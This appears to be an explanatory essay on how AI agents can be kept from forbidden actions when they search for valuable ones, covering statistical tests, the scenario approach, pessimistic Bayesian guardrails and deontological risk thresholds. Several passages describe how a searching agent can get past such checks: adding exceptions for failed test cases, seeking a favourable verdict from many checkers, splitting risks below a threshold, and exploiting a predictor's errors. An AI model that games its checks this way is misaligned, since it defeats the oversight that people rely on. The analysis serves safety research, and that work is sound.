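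The other problem was to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes without making episodes of dangerously low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed doses that made such episodes more common, even though its objective penalized them. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data.

The bounds in these experiments came from standard statistical tools, such as Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality, and are only as reliable as those tools' assumptions. The test cases must also resemble the cases the agent meets later for the bounds to apply. Thomas and colleagues say their framework does not address undesirable behavior the user never considered. For example, if the company's measure g covers only the choice of supplier, the delegate can pass the test and still buy the €50,000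 machine.

Returning "No Solution Found" counts as satisfying the constraint, so the guarantee does not imply that 95% of returned solutions are permitted. If nearly all candidates are unacceptable, most of those that pass the test may also be unacceptable. The same can happen when an agent searches until something passes a check.

### Repeated attempts at the test

Suppose the company tests its delegate on 59 new requests and accepts it only if none of the 59 purchases is forbidden. A delegate that makes forbidden purchases 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing (0.95⁵⁹). If the company replaces each rejected delegate with one that is just as bad and tests it on 59 new requests, the chance that one passes within 20 attempts is 63%. Revising a delegate until it passes is also a form of search, even if every revision is a sincere attempt to fix the problem.

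The company can allow for this by dividing its tolerance among the attempts, as Thind and colleagues did when they certified 40 margins. With 20 attempts, each may have a 0.25% chance of passing a delegate with a 5% violation rate, which requires 117 requests without a violation instead of 59. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the company can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving the allowance each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first three attempts then need 72, 86 and 99 requests.

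Reusing the same 59 requests is riskier, and the risk depends on what the delegate learns from a failure. If it learns only that it failed, dividing the tolerance still works, because its next proposal cannot depend on any other detail of the test. If it also learns which purchases caused the failure, it can add an exception for each one and pass next time without becoming any safer on other requests.

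Lam and Qian split the data so that their test doesn't have to cover every possible decision. They use one part to solve the problem at several levels of caution, and the other to pick the best solution that appears to be permitted. If they try 20 levels, the test only has to allow for 20 candidates, however many decision variables there are. For normal errors, a simple union bound would then require a margin of 2.81 standard errors.

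A failed test leaves the agent without a solution. Prinster and colleagues note that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained.

### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach* uses all the data for choosing and still gives a guarantee. In the basic form that Lam and Qian describe, the agent has a set of recorded scenarios, each of which imposes its own constraint, and it picks the best decision that satisfies all of them. Campi and Garatti (2008) calculated how likely that decision is to break the constraint from a new scenario. For a convex problem with d decision variables and N recorded scenarios, this probability averages at most

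d/(N + 1).

Suppose a company sets spending levels for five departments, and each day's cash flow limits their spending. If the company picks the best levels that would have stayed within the limits on all 999 recorded days, the chance of exceeding the limit on a new day averages at most 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This bound holds even though the levels can take infinitely many values, because it depends only on the number of levels and the number of recorded days.

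We can see why by adding the new day to the record and solving the problem again with all 1,000 days. If the earlier solution breaks the new day's limit, the new day must be one whose removal changes the solution. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d constraints have this property. With two variables, for instance, the best point is often a corner where two lines meet, and removing any other line does not change it. Here there are five variables, so at most five days have the property. All 1,000 days are equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new day is one of those five or fewer is at most 5/1,000.

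This is an average over the records the company might have had. Campi and Garatti also bound the chance of an unlucky record. The probability that the solution breaks more than a fraction ε of new constraints is at most the probability of fewer than d successes in N independent trials, each succeeding with probability ε. With five variables (d = 5) and 999 days (N = 999), the chance that the violation rate exceeds 1% is at most 2.9%.

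The approach needs no prior and no model of the errors, but it does make several assumptions:

- The recorded scenarios are independent draws from the same source as future ones.
- The problem is convex. Any blend of two decisions that a scenario allows must also be allowed, and the cost of a blend must not exceed the same blend of the two costs.
- A solution exists for every set of scenarios, and there is a rule for breaking ties.
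- The agent does not drop inconvenient scenarios or draw new ones until it likes the result.

The clerk cannot use the formula, because choosing from a list of vans is not a convex problem. Suppose there are a thousand options, and a scenario forbids each one half of the time, independently of the others. With ten scenarios, about one option satisfies all ten by luck, and an eleventh scenario has a 50% chance of forbidding it. If we treated the choice as a single variable, the formula would wrongly put that chance at no more than 1/11, or 9%, on average.

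The approach works better for circumstances that vary from day to day than for doubt about what a fixed rule means. "Cost" either includes insurance or it doesn't, and the clerk can't draw independent samples of its meaning. She could generate scenarios from her own beliefs about the rule, but the guarantee would then depend on those beliefs, as it does with a prior.

The number of scenarios must also grow in proportion to the number of variables. An average violation rate of 0.5% requires 999 scenarios with five variables and 9,999 with fifty. Lam and Qian cite several later refinements that need fewer scenarios.

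### The most pessimistic theory that remains plausible

Another approach is to be cautious about the theories behind the estimates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If they vote, the others may outvote the member who correctly predicts harm. If the committee instead acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it cannot underestimate that probability, because the highest figure is at least as high as the right member's.

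The method ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The agent then judges each action by the highest probability of harm under any theory it has kept.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

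Averaging the theories in this example gives a risk of 2.5%. With α = 0.05, the agent keeps theories A and B and uses a risk of 5%. With α = 0.01, it also keeps theory C and uses 60%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the agent's estimate of it. This guarantee holds for all actions and times simultaneously, so it covers whichever action the agent selects, however long it searches.

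The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the inverse of a true theory's posterior probability does not increase on average as data arrive. The probability that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ or more is therefore at most δ. For example, if the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is at most a 5% chance that its posterior ever falls below 1 in 20,000. As long as the posterior stays above that level, a small enough α keeps the theory in consideration.

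The union bound also allowed each of a thousand forbidden actions a chance of one in 20,000. Both figures come from dividing 5% by a thousand, but here the thousand are equally weighted theories, and the number of actions doesn't affect the result.

The prior can be wrong, but it must give the true theory some weight, which is the realizability assumption that Demski doubted. The agent must also know a lower limit for that weight to set α. In the earlier example, an action is permitted under nine of ten equally likely readings of a rule but not under the true one. An agent using the pessimistic bound rejects that action as long as it still considers the true reading.

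### A test with explosions

Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated agent that chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action has a hidden average reward, and the episode ends with an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most valuable actions are also the most dangerous. The agent considers 1,024 possible reward rules, one of which is true. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

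When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and the agent earned little and seldom exploded. When α was close to one, the guardrail seldom rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging over the posterior, though sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The test could not show how much pessimism helps when the prior gives the truth too little weight, because the simulation drew the true rule from the agent's own prior, which made averaging already well calibrated.

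With 1,024 equally likely rules, a guarantee at the 95% level requires α below about 0.00005, but small values of α made the agent too cautious to earn much. With larger values, the agent's risk estimate still exceeded the true risk in most cases, but it was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. An overall success rate can therefore hide failures on the risky actions that the guardrail is meant to catch.

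Some explosions came from accepted risk, not estimation error. Explosions were still frequent when a guardrail used the true rule but was set to allow a 10% risk at each step, because 25 such steps end in an explosion 93% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues have no bound on how many harmless actions the method rejects. Their proof covers any search over actions, but only if the posteriors are calculated exactly. That is usually too hard, so a neural network might have to estimate them, and the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

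### Later guardrails

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a single predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior. The proposed guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. For example, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of harm raises the log-odds by 0.7. The guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm rather than the probability under the most pessimistic plausible theory, so any extra caution must come from a low threshold.

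They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, which nothing in the training rewards. Their safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth, and it does not cover uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also accept that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions.

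A search over actions could find those questions. If the predictor is overconfident about one proposal in a million, and an agent submits a million independent proposals, there is a 63% chance that the predictor is overconfident about at least one of them. One such mistake may be enough to produce a false permission, so the argument about coordinated errors gives little reassurance here.

Another approach makes the agent itself pessimistic. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealized Bayesian agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which also considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar situations that might lead to −L. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 999, the mentor takes over if the agent predicts a 0.2% chance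 of receiving −999 from then on and a reward of 1 otherwise.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent's own optimizing policy does not cause any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The agent also comes to perform about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time, while deferring to mentors less and less often. The agent is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's earlier one, which planned for the worst case among several world models, and it has a tighter safety bound. But the proofs still assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers, and if a mentor has already done something forbidden, the guarantee no longer keeps the agent from doing the same.

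### What each method assumes and gives up

| Method | What the allowance grows with | Main assumptions | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for the search | Number of options | The error model is right far into the tail | Permitted actions near the boundary |
| Separate test | Number of attempts at the test | Test cases resemble later ones, and people judge them correctly | Data for choosing, and sometimes any solution at all |
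| Scenario approach | Number of decision variables | Independent scenarios and a convex problem | Decisions that even one recorded scenario rules out |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory | Number of theories, if they start out equally likely | The true theory is on the list, with a known minimum weight | Actions that look too risky under any plausible theory |

These methods differ more in how they handle doubt about what a rule means than in how they handle the size of the search. If the clerk has wrongly left insurance out of the cost, a margin calculated from the mechanic's errors does not allow for her mistake. The pessimistic bound does, but only if she has thought of the right reading and given it enough weight. A separate test can reveal the mistake even if she has never thought of the right reading, provided that the council judges the test cases, because its rulings reflect what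 it meant by "cost". Where it is practical for people to make such rulings, a separate test depends least on the agent's understanding of the rule.

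## How sure an agent should be that an action is permitted

Margins and tests of this kind all start from a tolerance, such as a 5% chance of accepting a forbidden action. Statistics cannot determine what the tolerance should be, because even an agent with perfectly accurate probabilities needs a rule for how much risk of wrongdoing it may take. That rule affects which actions the agent will find when it searches for valuable ones.

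### Fifty expected violations

Suppose an agent acts only if it considers an action at least 95% likely to be permitted, and its probabilities are calibrated over the actions it selects. If the actions that meet this threshold average 99%, then 1,000 of them picked at random would include about 10 forbidden ones. But if the most valuable options are all at exactly 95%, an agent that always takes the most valuable one will take about 50 forbidden actions in 1,000 choices. The agent expected 50, so it did not overestimate how likely its actions were to be permitted.

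The more actions an agent considers, the surer it should be that an action is permitted before taking it. Suppose that, of the actions that pass the agent's check, one in ten is 95% likely to be permitted and the rest are each about 99.4% likely, but the less certain ones are worth more. If the agent picks the most valuable action that passes, then the more actions it considers, the more likely it is to pick one that is only 95% likely to be permitted.

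| Passing actions to choose from | Expected forbidden actions in 1,000 choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 35 |
| 30 | 48 |
| 100 | 50 |

The threshold sets the highest risk the agent may take on any one action. When the agent searches widely, the actions it chooses usually carry about that much risk. A company that chose 95% because it expected about 10 violations will see more than that, even though the agent's own estimates predicted the higher number.

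Another agent rates its selected actions as 99% likely to be permitted, but only 95% of them are. Over 1,000 choices, it also commits about 50 forbidden actions, but it expected 10. Only their forecasts distinguish the two agents. If a forecast of 10 were right, more than 20 violations would occur less than one time in 500, so 1,000 choices are enough to tell bias from accepted risk.

The overconfident agent needs better probabilities, whereas the calibrated agent needs a stricter threshold. A threshold of 99% would keep the calibrated agent to about 10 violations. The company could instead limit the average risk over all choices to 1%, but the agent could then use up the whole allowance on ten actions it knows are forbidden, if they were valuable enough.

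### No risk, or any risk short of certainty

Moral philosophers face the same question about actions that might be wrong. *Deontological* theories include constraints, which forbid certain kinds of action even when those actions would have better consequences. An *absolutist* theory has constraints that no benefit can override, such as a ban on punishing the innocent.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways an absolutist could treat an action that might break a constraint. The first is to forbid the action if the probability of a violation is above zero. But almost anything a person does might break a promise she has forgotten, so if promises bind absolutely, she is permitted to do almost nothing. The second is to forbid the action only if a violation is certain. The constraint would then almost never apply, and a strong search would select the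 most valuable action, however likely it was to be forbidden. The third is to forbid the action if the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold between zero and one.

Under a milder version of zero tolerance, the agent takes whichever action has the lowest risk of a violation and considers value only to break ties. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that such an agent would hardly dare to act. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk also exposes the permission estimate directly to the optimizer's curse.

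### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that thresholds lead to a contradiction, using an example that Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot that skier. You ought to shoot a skier who is trying to kill, but you must never shoot one who is unaware of the danger, and you can't tell which kind either of them is.

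Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The argument then goes as follows:

1. You must not act if the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%. If it is below 5%, you ought to shoot to save the ten.
2. Shooting skier 1 has a 4% chance of killing an innocent person, so you ought to do it.
3. Shooting skier 2 also has a 4% chance, so you ought to do that.
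4. If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.
5. Therefore you ought to shoot both skiers.
6. But shooting both has a 7.84% chance (1 − 0.96²) of killing at least one innocent person, so you must not do it.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* calculates the same 7.84% using an example of two defendants who are each 96% likely to be guilty.

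Huemer limits premise 4 to actions that are each right whether or not one does the other. Without this limit, the premise would fail in one of his examples, where cutting either the red wire or the blue wire defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off. The limited premise is enough for the argument, because shooting one skier doesn't change the reasons for shooting the other.

A defender of thresholds could reject premise 4, or could reject applying the threshold to both shots together in step 6. If the threshold applies only to single actions, an agent that may not take a 7.84% risk in one step may take it in two. A strong search would then favor plans that split a large risk into small ones.

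If the threshold applies to the whole series, the company's delegate eventually has to stop. At a 0.1% risk per purchase, it could make 51 purchases before the next one took the total risk above 5%. It would choose the 51 most valuable options.

Huemer argues that this would make criminal justice impossible. Even if courts convicted only people whose chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, those chances would add up to more than the threshold over millions of trials. Giving each juror a separate allowance also has odd results. A juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure at her next trial, while the juror beside her needed only 95%. Similarly, the company could double its allowance by hiring a second delegate.

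### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people, and the pair of skiers is not a third person with rights of its own. Each skier faces a 4% risk of being wronged, but nobody faces a risk of 7.84%. The threshold therefore doesn't apply to the pair, so you may shoot both.

This allows criminal courts, which are almost certain to punish some innocent people each year but may impose only a small risk on any one person. Huemer points out that the contradiction returns when both risks fall on the same person, though he grants that such cases may be rarer.

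When an agent works for someone else, the risks of its actions usually all fall on the same party. If it makes several unauthorized purchases for a company, for example, each one wrongs that company. Looking at the risks to each person separately therefore doesn't help.

Huemer also shows what a limit for each person would allow. Suppose nobody may face more than a 10% risk of a rights violation, and a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

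- He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, who are all innocent with a probability of 10% and all combatants otherwise.
- He can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

The rule forbids shooting the one man but allows the other two options, because under them no individual's risk exceeds 10%. The soldier would have to destroy a city rather than shoot a man who is probably a combatant.

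A soldier seldom has a computer like that, but an agent with many options can look for similar plans. Under a 5% limit, a plan that exposes each of a million people to a 4.9% risk of wrongful death is acceptable if its benefits are large enough, even though it would kill 49,000 of them on average. An agent that searches hard under this rule will favor plans that spread risk over many people, none of whom can be identified beforehand as a victim.

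### One choice or a thousand

Tarsney's solution is to judge each choice separately. A combination of choices has no risk level of its own to compare with the threshold, and is permissible if each choice in it is. He therefore lets you shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, as long as you could also have shot either one alone. But if a single bullet through both is the only way to save anyone, you face one choice with a 7.84% risk and must not fire. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive.

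Tarsney accepts this drawback because he thinks absolutists must accept it at some point. His argument starts with a person who takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do the same for different groups. One person may then do it a thousand times, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is now 99.996%. The case then changes so that the master button is the only one, then so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, and finally so that their names are known. By the end, she may kill ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids. Tarsney thinks the best step to object to is the one that combines a thousand choices into one.

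An agent's permissions would then depend on how its options divide into separate choices. Two agents could affect the same people in the same way, yet only one would comply with the rule, just because it could have stopped halfway. Under this rule, a strong search tends to select large plans made up of separate decisions, each just below the threshold.

### Where a threshold might come from

Anyone who proposes a threshold must explain why it is 5% rather than 4% or 6%. Tarsney derives a minimum standard from *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of worth, and more likely to reach some level.

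In his example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. On an absolutist view, the possible results, from worst to best, are breaking a promise, painting without having promised, enjoying the game without having promised, and keeping a promise. Let p be the probability that he promised. The probability of a result at least as good as enjoying the game without having promised is p if he paints and 1 − p if he goes to the game. For each of the other results, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to lead to something at least that good, so painting dominates if p is one half or more.

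The threshold can be lower. Painting dominates once p reaches 0.4 if there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and he will have a worse time than he would painting.

Tarsney's argument sets a limit of one half that even a permissive absolutist must respect, but it doesn't make a 49% risk acceptable for every constraint. The same limit applies to a white lie and to punishing an innocent person, and Tarsney leaves room for stricter rules. If an agent required only that an action be more likely than not to be permitted, a strong search could lead it to actions that barely meet that standard, and almost 500 of every 1,000 could be forbidden.

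The agent also has to compare the threshold with the total probability that the action is forbidden, not with the probability of each way it could be forbidden. Barrington imagines a commander, Boris, whose test missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing 100 civilians. If he may ignore possibilities below 0.3%, he must still take this one into account. Another commander, Doris, has an identical missile, but hers would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each possibility has a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and fires. An agent could ignore any risk this way by dividing it into specific enough possibilities.

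A limit on the total probability of a violation still treats minor and grave violations alike. Barrington instead proposes *filtered maximization*, which gives each possible outcome a "duty value", removes every action whose expected duty value is too low, and picks the remaining action with the highest expected value. Suppose a minor violation has a duty value of −1, a grave one has −100, and the cutoff is −0.5. The agent may then take up to a 50% risk of the minor violation but only up to a 0.5% risk of the grave one.

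This is the village clerk's procedure with a more discriminating permission check. An agent searching for value can still choose actions that are just above the cutoff or that it has misjudged.

### Weighing a violation by its probability

The alternative to a threshold is to weight a possible violation by its probability. If a violation that is certain has weight W against an action, then a violation with probability p has weight pW. Huemer recommends this rule, and Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, defends a version of it for deontologists.

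The rule avoids the contradiction about the skiers. Shooting either skier alone has an expected moral disvalue of 0.04W and saves ten people. Shooting both doubles these figures to 0.08W and twenty people, so if each shot is worth its risk, both together are too.

It also affects where a search stops. In the earlier example, forbidden actions are worth 2 more on average than permitted ones. Suppose the agent counts a violation as a loss of 10 in the same units and uses accurate probabilities that take the action's value into account.

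| Value of the passing action | Probability that it is forbidden | Value minus 10 × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.59 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 70% | −3.02 |
| 5 | 95% | −4.46 |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 2.00 |

The score is highest, at about 1.6, for actions worth 2.1, which have about a 5% chance of being forbidden. Above that value, the extra risk outweighs the extra value. An agent that took the most valuable of 10,000 passing actions would choose a forbidden one 80% of the time, but an agent that maximized the score would keep the risk to about 5%. If this second agent counted a violation as a loss of 100, it would prefer actions worth about 0.9, with a risk of 0.5%.

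The main objection, shown in the last row, is that an action worth more than about 11.6 outweighs even a certain violation, so the agent will take it knowing that it is forbidden. If values are normally distributed, the agent will practically never find such an action. But if the chance that a forbidden action is worth more than x were 1/x³, about one forbidden action in 1,600 would be valuable enough, and a strong search would find these. A larger W would make them rarer but not eliminate them.

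Huemer accepts this consequence. He thinks rights can matter a great deal and still be overridden in extreme circumstances, and he sees no evidence for the absolutist's stronger claim. Tarsney thinks a deontologist who adopts this approach gives up most of what made the theory distinctive. The approach faces a further difficulty when someone else has set the rules. The company may have meant its spending limit to be binding, not to be weighed against the benefits of exceeding it. If so, the delegate isn't entitled to exceed it merely because a machine is a bargain.

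Lazar tries to preserve more of the deontological view by limiting which reasons can outweigh others. He separates reasons that *require* an action from reasons that only *justify* it, using runaway trolleys as examples. You may divert a trolley from ten people toward two. If one trolley threatens ten strangers and another threatens your son, and you can stop only one, you may save your son. But you may not save him by diverting the trolley toward two other people. If all these reasons were on a single scale, saving your son would outweigh saving the ten, and saving the ten would outweigh killing the two, so you would be allowed to kill the two to save him.

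One of Lazar's rules permits an action if no probability-weighted requiring reasons count against it, or if the weighted justifying and requiring reasons in its favor outweigh those against it. The actions a search selects under this rule depend on which benefits can justify a violation. If saving lives can justify breaking into a computer but profit cannot, no amount of profit will lead the agent to do it, though the chance to save enough lives might. The objection about extreme value still applies, but only to the kinds of value that can justify the act.

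Lazar also argues against thresholds in general. When a risk seems to deserve more or less weight than its probability gives it, he thinks the reason is usually how serious the wrong is, and that the difference should be counted as part of that seriousness. For example, he holds that killing an innocent person in war is worse if the soldier thought the victim was likely to be innocent. But he leaves open how to judge a series of choices, since a choice can look different on its own than as part of the series.

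Weighing violations by their probability still depends on accurate estimates. If a violation counts as a loss of W = 10, underestimating its probability by 10 percentage points overstates the action's value by 1. A larger W also strengthens the selection for actions whose risks are underestimated, as a larger λ does in reinforcement learning.

An agent could weigh risks this way below a fixed ceiling and refuse any action whose risk is above it. That rules out known violations, but it brings back Jackson and Smith's problem for pairs of actions near the ceiling.

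### Doubtful permissions in Catholic moral theology

Catholic theologians debated a similar question for centuries. When learned opinion is divided over whether a law forbids an action, may a person go ahead? There were three main answers:

- *Tutiorism*, from the Latin for "safer", requires her to follow the opinion that the action is forbidden. In its strictest form, she must do so even if the case for permission is much stronger. Pope Alexander VIII condemned that form in 1690.
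- *Probabiliorism* lets her act if the opinion that the action is permitted is more probable than the opposite opinion.
- *Probabilism* lets her act if the opinion in favor is solidly probable, even if the opposite is more probable. The Dominican Bartolomé de Medina set out this view in 1577.

An opinion was "probable" here if good arguments or respected authorities supported it, so two opposite opinions could both be probable. The word did not mean a number between zero and one. With that caveat, Tarsney identifies probabiliorism with a threshold of one half. His dominance argument implies that the absolutist must be at least that strict when one option is certainly permissible and the other is doubtful.

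Under tutiorism, a strong search would select the best of the actions that no serious author forbids, and would miss any valuable action that is permitted but disputed. Under probabiliorism, it would tend to select actions for which the case in favor is only slightly stronger than the case against. Under probabilism, it could select an action that most authorities condemn, as long as a respectable minority allows it.

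Probabilists defended this freedom by arguing that a law binds people only if the lawgiver has made it known. If competent judges cannot agree that a law covers a case, they argued, it has not been made known well enough to bind anyone. On this view, the clerk was permitted to leave insurance out of the cost if the council's wording supported that reading, even if the other reading was somewhat more likely.

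They did not usually extend this freedom to doubts about facts when other people could get hurt. A hunter who sees something move in the bushes may not shoot just because it is probably a deer. So probabilism might excuse the clerk for choosing a convenient reading of "cost", but not for hoping that a worn gearbox will last. The excuse is weaker when she can ask the council what it meant.

Search also weakens the argument from unclear laws. A person who comes across a doubtful case in ordinary life has some grounds to say the lawgiver should have been clearer. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the most valuable doubtful one may find a case that no lawgiver could have foreseen, and it can do so for almost any rule.

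Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657. In the fifth letter, a Jesuit explains that the authority of a single learned doctor can make an opinion probable. Pascal complains that, since the doctors disagree, one can always find an author who allows the act. In 1679, Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that even a slight probability is enough. This ruled out the laxest versions of probabilism but left open how much authority an opinion needs.

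Pascal objects to searching for a favorable verdict, as an agent does when it keeps asking checkers until one approves. Each author may be careful and usually right, but the reader may still be following bad advice because she chose the author for the answer. A company that lets its delegate rely on any qualified lawyer's opinion has the same problem. It can avoid this by making the delegate name the lawyer before hearing the opinion and then abide by it.
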